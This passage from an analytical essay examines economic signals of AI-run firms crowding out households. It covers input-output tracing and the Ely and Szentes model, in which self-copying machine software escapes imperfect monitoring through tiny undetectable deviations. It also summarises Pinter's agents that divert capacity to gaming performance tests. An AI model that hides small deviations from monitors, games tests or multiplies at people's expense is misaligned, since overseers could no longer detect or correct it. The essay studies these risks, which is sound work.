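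Tracing purchases can expose a loop like Alexander's, in which nothing reaches a household, but it is much less useful for detecting the production web. In the fastest version of Critch's story, automated organizations are building 100,000 free houses a day by the end of the first year, and almost everyone is delighted. An outsider who checked only whether goods were reaching people would find more goods than ever, while people were already losing the ability to stop the firms that made them.

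## Whether production reaches households

The efficient-automation reading depends on households buying the supply chain's final output, but a firm's trading records may not show whether they do. Suppose an economy has three AI-run firms. S makes steel, R makes mining robots and X makes finished products. The table shows all their sales for a year, in millions of dollars, in two versions of this economy.

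| Sale | First economy | Second economy |
|---|---|---|
| S to R | 80 | 80 |
| S to X | 20 | 20 |
| R to S | 60 | 60 |
| R to X | 20 | 20 |
| X to households | 100 | 0 |
| X to S (new mines) | 0 | 40 |
| All sales | 280 | 220 |

In the first economy, S makes a profit of $40 million and X makes $60 million, while R breaks even. Households own the firms, receive the $100 million and spend it on X's products. In the second economy, S spends its $40 million on new mines from X, and households get nothing.

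S trades only with AI-run firms in both economies, so its automated-counterparty share is 100% in both. R's accounts are also the same in both. Households buy 36% of all output sold in the first economy (100 of 280) and none in the second. A test for value closure across all three firms would show the difference, but to run it, an outsider would need to know who X's customers are.

### Following sales to the final buyer

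Input–output accounts, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, trace sales through any number of firms. In the first economy, $20 million of S's $100 million in sales goes to X, and from there to households. The other $80 million goes to R. R sells a quarter of its output to X, so another $20 million reaches households that way, and the remaining $60 million returns to S inside R's robots. Each pass between S and R therefore sends 40% on to households and 60% back. After n passes, the share that has reached households is

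1 − 0.6ⁿ,

which is 40% after one pass, 78% after three and 99% after ten. All of S's output ends up serving households, although S has never sold them anything.

Statisticians get the same answer by working backwards from the final purchase. In the first economy, R uses $1 of steel for each dollar of robots it sells, S uses 60 cents of robots for each dollar of steel, and X uses 20 cents of each for each dollar of its products. If s, r and x are the three firms' outputs, then

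s = r + 0.2x and r = 0.6s + 0.2x.

When households buy $100 million from X, s must be 100 and r must be 80, which is exactly what S and R produce. For an economy with thousands of industries, the same equations are usually written as

**x** = (I − A)⁻¹**f**,

where **x** lists each industry's output, A lists what each industry uses per dollar of output, I is the identity matrix and **f** lists the final purchases. In the second economy, this method traces all the steel and robots to the $40 million of new mines.

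Like the share of intermediate inputs in the last section, the 36% figure depends on how many firms the work passes through. If S and R merged, their sales to each other would disappear from the accounts, and households would buy 71% of all output sold (100 of 140). Dividing household purchases by GDP avoids this problem. The result is 100% in the first economy and zero in the second, with or without the merger.

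### What data the tracing would need

Published industry tables don't separate AI-run firms from others, so they could hide a loop of AI-run firms selling to one another. Suppose human-run steel mills sell $100 million of steel to carmakers, and AI-run mills sell $100 million to firms that make robots for AI-run mines. The table would show half of all steel going into cars. Anyone using it would probably assume that carmakers also buy half of the AI-run mills' steel, when they buy none of it.

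To avoid this, a statistical agency would need invoices that name the buyer and the seller, like the Italian records described earlier, and a list of which firms are AI-run. It would also need to know whether each buyer used a product up or kept it as investment. Exports would be harder to trace, because the agency would need another country's records to find out whether X's products went to families or to mines.

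Even perfect invoice data can't show whether an investment will eventually serve households. A new mine counts as a final purchase, so the trace stops there. But a mine that opens this year may supply copper for kettles in ten years, or for robots that dig more mines.

### Owners who choose to reinvest

The second economy could also be one in which people are fully in charge. S's owners may have decided to put all profit into mines for now, knowing they can stop whenever they like. Sales, prices and profits would be the same if the owners had lost all control.

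The owners could easily test the difference by ordering S to pay out $4 million of its profit, a tenth of the total, and seeing whether the money arrived. If it did and they spent it at X, household purchases would rise from zero to $4 million. X might need a year or two to start making something households wanted, and that delay would also be informative.

Owners may willingly consume very little if AI does most of the work. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, includes a simple model in which households own all the AI capacity and freely divide their income between consumption and new capacity. They consume a fraction

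1 − βγ

of income, where β measures how much they value the future and γ is AI's share of production. If β is 0.96 and AI accounts for 40% of production, households consume about 62% of income. If AI accounts for 95%, they consume only about 9%. The exact numbers depend on an assumption that all AI capacity wears out each period, which exaggerates how much people must reinvest. Still, a low household share can be what the owners want.

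### A model of machines that copy themselves

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study an economy in which people own everything but may end up with nothing. Firms use machines and electricity to produce output. Each machine's software divides that output between consumer goods and new machines, which carry copies of the same software. People decide only how much electricity each machine gets.

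Every machine wears out after one round of production, so the economy has to replace it. More machines produce more in total, but the supply of electricity is fixed, so each one gets less of it and produces less.

Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that receives e units produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output. With 100 machines, each gets one unit of electricity and produces two units of output. One unit has to replace the machine, and the other can be a consumer good. People get 100 goods, the most this economy can provide. With 300 machines, each gets a third of a unit of electricity and produces one unit of output, which has to replace the machine. Total output has risen from 200 to 300, but nothing is left for people.

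The best software therefore makes exactly one copy of itself and turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. Ely and Szentes ask what happens if a copying error creates a few machines that make slightly more than one copy. They count an economy as evolutionarily stable if such mutants, while still too rare to affect prices, either die out or stay rare.

### When buyers can read the software

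If buyers can see exactly what each machine's software does, machines with different software can sell at different prices. In the example, suppose consumer goods, normal machines and units of electricity each cost $1. A firm that runs a normal machine spends $1 on the machine and $1 on electricity, and sells its output for $2.

Suppose a mutant makes 1.2 copies of itself and 0.8 consumer goods, and buyers pay nothing for mutants. A firm that runs one earns 80 cents from the goods but pays $1 for electricity, so it loses 20 cents. No other amount of electricity would make the mutant profitable, so the firm leaves it unplugged and it makes no copies.

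But transparency alone isn't enough. If buyers pay $1 for every machine, including mutants, the firm sells the 1.2 copies and 0.8 goods for $2 and breaks even. It has no reason to unplug the mutant, which then multiplies. Both sets of prices are consistent, because a machine's value depends on what its copies will sell for. Ely and Szentes prove that some prices keep mutants in check when software is transparent, but they don't prove that a market will arrive at those prices.

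At the other extreme, buyers know nothing about the software, so all machines sell at the same price and get the same electricity. A mutant that makes 1.2 copies then outgrows a normal machine that makes one, and the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines produce only more machines.

### Why small deviations escape detection

The main result covers the cases in between, where a buyer sees a noisy signal of how many copies a machine's producer made before deciding whether to buy the machine. If the error is at most a in either direction, normal machines give readings between 1 − a and 1 + a, and buyers treat every reading in that range as normal. A mutant that makes h copies is detected only if its reading is above 1 + a.

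Ely and Szentes assume the worst for the mutant, which is that buyers scrap all its copies whenever the reading is too high. On average, the number of copies that survive is still

h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(z) is the probability that the error is z or less. If this number is above 1 for any h, mutants can invade.

In the table's example, a is 0.1 and the probability of an error falls in a straight line as the error grows, reaching zero at ±0.1.

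| Copies the mutant makes | Chance that its reading is too high | Average number of surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.125% | 1.0037 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.0050 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |

Mutants that make many extra copies die out, but those that make only a few spread. Halving the number of extra copies halves a mutant's reproductive advantage but reduces its chance of detection by three quarters. However good the monitoring is, some mutants make so few extra copies that they gain more than they lose. Ely and Szentes conclude that any imperfection in transparency makes the efficient economy unstable, and that the only stable outcome is the one with no consumption.

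### How fast the mutants would spread

Better monitoring greatly slows the mutants' growth. In the example, the fastest-growing mutant increases by about 0.5% per generation, so it takes about 1,400 generations to become 1,000 times as common. If the error were a tenth as large, this would take about 138,000 generations. These times could be overestimates, because the calculation assumes that buyers scrap every copy whose reading is too high. Even so, a theorem about what eventually happens may be little help in predicting the next century, especially if a generation of machines lasts several years.

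The result also depends on how errors are distributed. The proof requires the probability of an error to fall smoothly to zero at the edge of the range. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely instead, a mutant that makes 1.01 copies would have a 5% chance of being detected, and an average of only 0.96 copies would survive. Halving the extra copies would halve both the advantage and the risk, so mutants that make only slightly more copies would have no special protection. If buyers scrapped every machine with an abnormal reading, the efficient economy would then be stable despite imperfect monitoring.

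Buyers in the model are also rather naive. Each looks at a single reading from the machine's producer and doesn't worry if it is high but still within the normal range. Real buyers could keep records of a machine's whole ancestry. With the errors in the table, the average of 100 readings would typically be off by only about 0.004, so a line of machines that made 1.01 copies in each generation would begin to stand out. This mutant needs 1,400 generations to become common, so careful buyers would have plenty of time to notice it.

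A more basic assumption is that machines install their own software on the machines they make. But people at a factory normally decide what software its products run, and that software can be replaced later. Ely and Szentes cite the use of AI to train other AI as a present-day example of copying. The comparison is reasonable only insofar as an AI system passes on its own tendencies and people don't correct them.

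### Why ownership does not help

Households in the model end up with nothing, even though they own the firms and all the electricity. In the efficient version of the example, however, they sell 100 units of electricity for $1 each and buy 100 consumer goods. Firms make no profit, because new firms would enter the market if they did, so all of households' income comes from electricity.

In the final state, extra electricity can produce only extra machines, which nobody needs. The prices of electricity and machines both fall to zero. Households still legally own 300 machines and the whole electricity supply, but both are worth nothing.

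People in the model can also unplug any machine, which is the power of refusal that Murphy's reply relies on. But refusing doesn't produce consumer goods. That requires a machine with better software, and people can't rewrite the software or tell which machines have the better version.

This is probably the least realistic part of the model. Once electricity was free and nobody had any consumer goods, a programmer who could make one old-fashioned machine would become very rich. Firms could also look for surviving machines of this kind by giving machines extra electricity and checking whether they produced any consumer goods. The outcome is plausible only if people have lost the ability to build, repair or test the software, not just to read it perfectly.

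People would also notice before consumption reached zero. Ely and Szentes don't describe how an economy gets from the first mutants to the final state, but extending the example gives a rough idea. Suppose every machine now makes 1.01 copies of itself, all machines share the electricity equally, and nobody scraps any.

| Generation | Machines | Total output | Consumer goods | People's share of output |
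|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 99 | 50% |
| 35 | 142 | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| 70 | 201 | 267 | 64 | 24% |
| 100 | 270 | 292 | 19 | 6% |
| 110 | 299 | 300 | 0 | 0% |

At first the change is easy to miss because output grows and people lose only a few goods. By generation 70 they have lost a third of their goods, but switching everything off would also take away the remaining 64. The decision would be easy for owners who could recognize the faulty machines, but others might keep waiting.

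Scrapping the surplus machines would slow the decline but might not prevent it. If owners kept only 100 machines in each generation, people would still get 99 goods. But a variety that made 1.02 copies would gradually replace the one that made 1.01, because more of its copies would be among the machines owners kept. People would then get 98 goods, and the next variety could leave them with 97. Ely and Szentes say that allowing free disposal makes their analysis more cumbersome but does not change it qualitatively.

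### Later versions and replies

The argument has circulated since at least 2023. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) summarize the 2023 version as a stark failure of the theorem that competitive markets are efficient. Pinter cites a December 2025 version and describes it as a model of self-propagating software under natural selection, so the central idea seems to have survived.

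Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about the first version, suggests several changes to the model. One is to let costs rise with production, which would make it harder for machines to keep copying themselves. However, the fixed electricity supply already limits the number of machines, and a mutant only has to outgrow normal machines, so rising costs would stop the mutant only if they slowed its growth more than theirs.

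The post also proposes better contracts between people and machines, since people in the 2023 version could do little except destroy a mutant once they detected it. In the 2024 version, a contract couldn't change how many copies a machine makes, because the machine's software fixes that number regardless of any reward. A third suggestion is to have mutants multiply at the expense of other kinds of machines rather than people. This could produce a milder outcome, but the post doesn't work it out.

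Pinter's main model comes closer to the second suggestion, because its AI agents respond to profits. Each agent divides its firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a performance test without doing the job. Its objective includes the firm's profit as well as the test score. When agents everywhere neglect useful work, firms hire fewer people and wages fall. Useful AI work then becomes more profitable, so the agents do more of it. No agent abandons useful work completely, because the last bit of it is so valuable.

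Prices restrain the agents less if their neglect can also cause a disaster that hits every firm at once. A disaster reduces profits but not test scores, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive. The economy can then have two stable states, one with little neglect and one with a lot. When Pinter asked four AI models to guess realistic values, the central answers implied that agents would divert 1–7% of capacity. This is weak evidence about real firms, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

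This doesn't refute Ely and Szentes, because Pinter keeps the agents' goals fixed. If agents that cared less about profit also spread faster, prices would influence agents' behavior less and less.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show how natural selection could favour AI systems that help people. Copies of an AI system tend to fail together because they share software and computers. If people are quicker to restore systems that have helped them, those systems lose less when their copies fail.

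Suppose a selfish system grows 10% a year and a helpful one 8%. After ten years, a failure hits both, and people restore 50% of the selfish copies and 90% of the helpful ones. The selfish system ends up 1.3 times its original size and the helpful one 1.9 times. But if the selfish system can restore 90% of its own copies, it ends up larger, at 2.3 times its original size. Lo and Zhao find that the helpful system's advantage depends on people correctly identifying helpful systems and on AI continuing to need human support. Even where selection favours some helpfulness, the amount may not be enough for people to survive.

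### When AI firms police each other

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) removes human control altogether. AI agents run farms that grow barley or hops, and a barley farmer and a hops farmer have to trade before either can make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to give to people and how much to spend on expanding. It follows a short written constitution, which it revises after each round. One version requires the agent to give people at least half of its beer.

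Generosity alone disappeared quickly in Chassang's simulations, because selfish farms expanded faster. It lasted longer when generous agents also refused to trade with selfish ones, but it still eventually collapsed. It lasted longest when agents shared their beer and shunned selfish partners only when enough other agents did the same, so they didn't ruin themselves when outnumbered.

This result makes trade among AI-run firms harder to interpret. Firms that refuse selfish partners would form a trading cluster that keeps beer reaching people. Selfish firms that spend everything on expansion might form a second cluster. Both clusters could have an automated-counterparty share of 100%, and only their deliveries to people would distinguish them.

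Chassang's result also depends on the agents being able to read each other's constitutions before they trade, so a firm that claims to share its beer can't secretly keep it. If constitutions were hard to read, small acts of selfishness might go undetected, much as small mutants do in Ely and Szentes's model.

### The share of output that goes to people

Ely and Szentes don't propose an indicator, but their model suggests that ownership and total output would be poor ones. People own all the firms in both the efficient economy and the ruined one. In the worked example, total output is 50% higher in the ruined economy, so growth would look like an improvement. The clearest warning is the fall in people's share of output, from half to zero.

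Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, suggests a way to define this share. Korinek treats people and machines alike, as entities that absorb spending to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. If people absorb H dollars and machines absorb M, people's share is

H / (H + M).

In the three-firm example, this ratio is 100/(100 + 0) in the first economy and 0/(0 + 40) in the second. Government spending would need care, since a hospital serves people but a data centre for an automated tax office may not.

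In the final state of Ely and Szentes's model, the price of machines is zero, so the share by value would be zero divided by zero. Well before then, falling machine prices could make M look small even as machines took more of the physical output. An analyst should also track quantities, such as the share of electricity or steel that goes into products for people.

A high share would not prove that people were getting what they wanted. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents shopping for people may misjudge their preferences. Random mistakes mostly cancel out across a large market. But if many agents favour the same marketplace or fall for the same trick, prices and production could move away from what people want, even though every purchase would still count as a household purchase.

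The share also doesn't distinguish between households. In the first three-firm economy, a single owner could receive the whole $100 million. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports Korinek's view that, without corrective action, the spread of such machines would make life unlivable for the vast majority of people. An average might not show this, so the figures should be broken down by income.

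The national share may also fall too late to give a useful warning. Suppose AI-run firms produce 5% of GDP and none of it reaches households, while 70% of everything else does. The national share would be 66.5%, which few people would find alarming. If the AI-run part grew by 20% a year and the rest by 2%, the national share would fall by only about four percentage points over the first five years. After 18 years, it would be about 35%. A separate figure for AI-run firms would be zero from the start.
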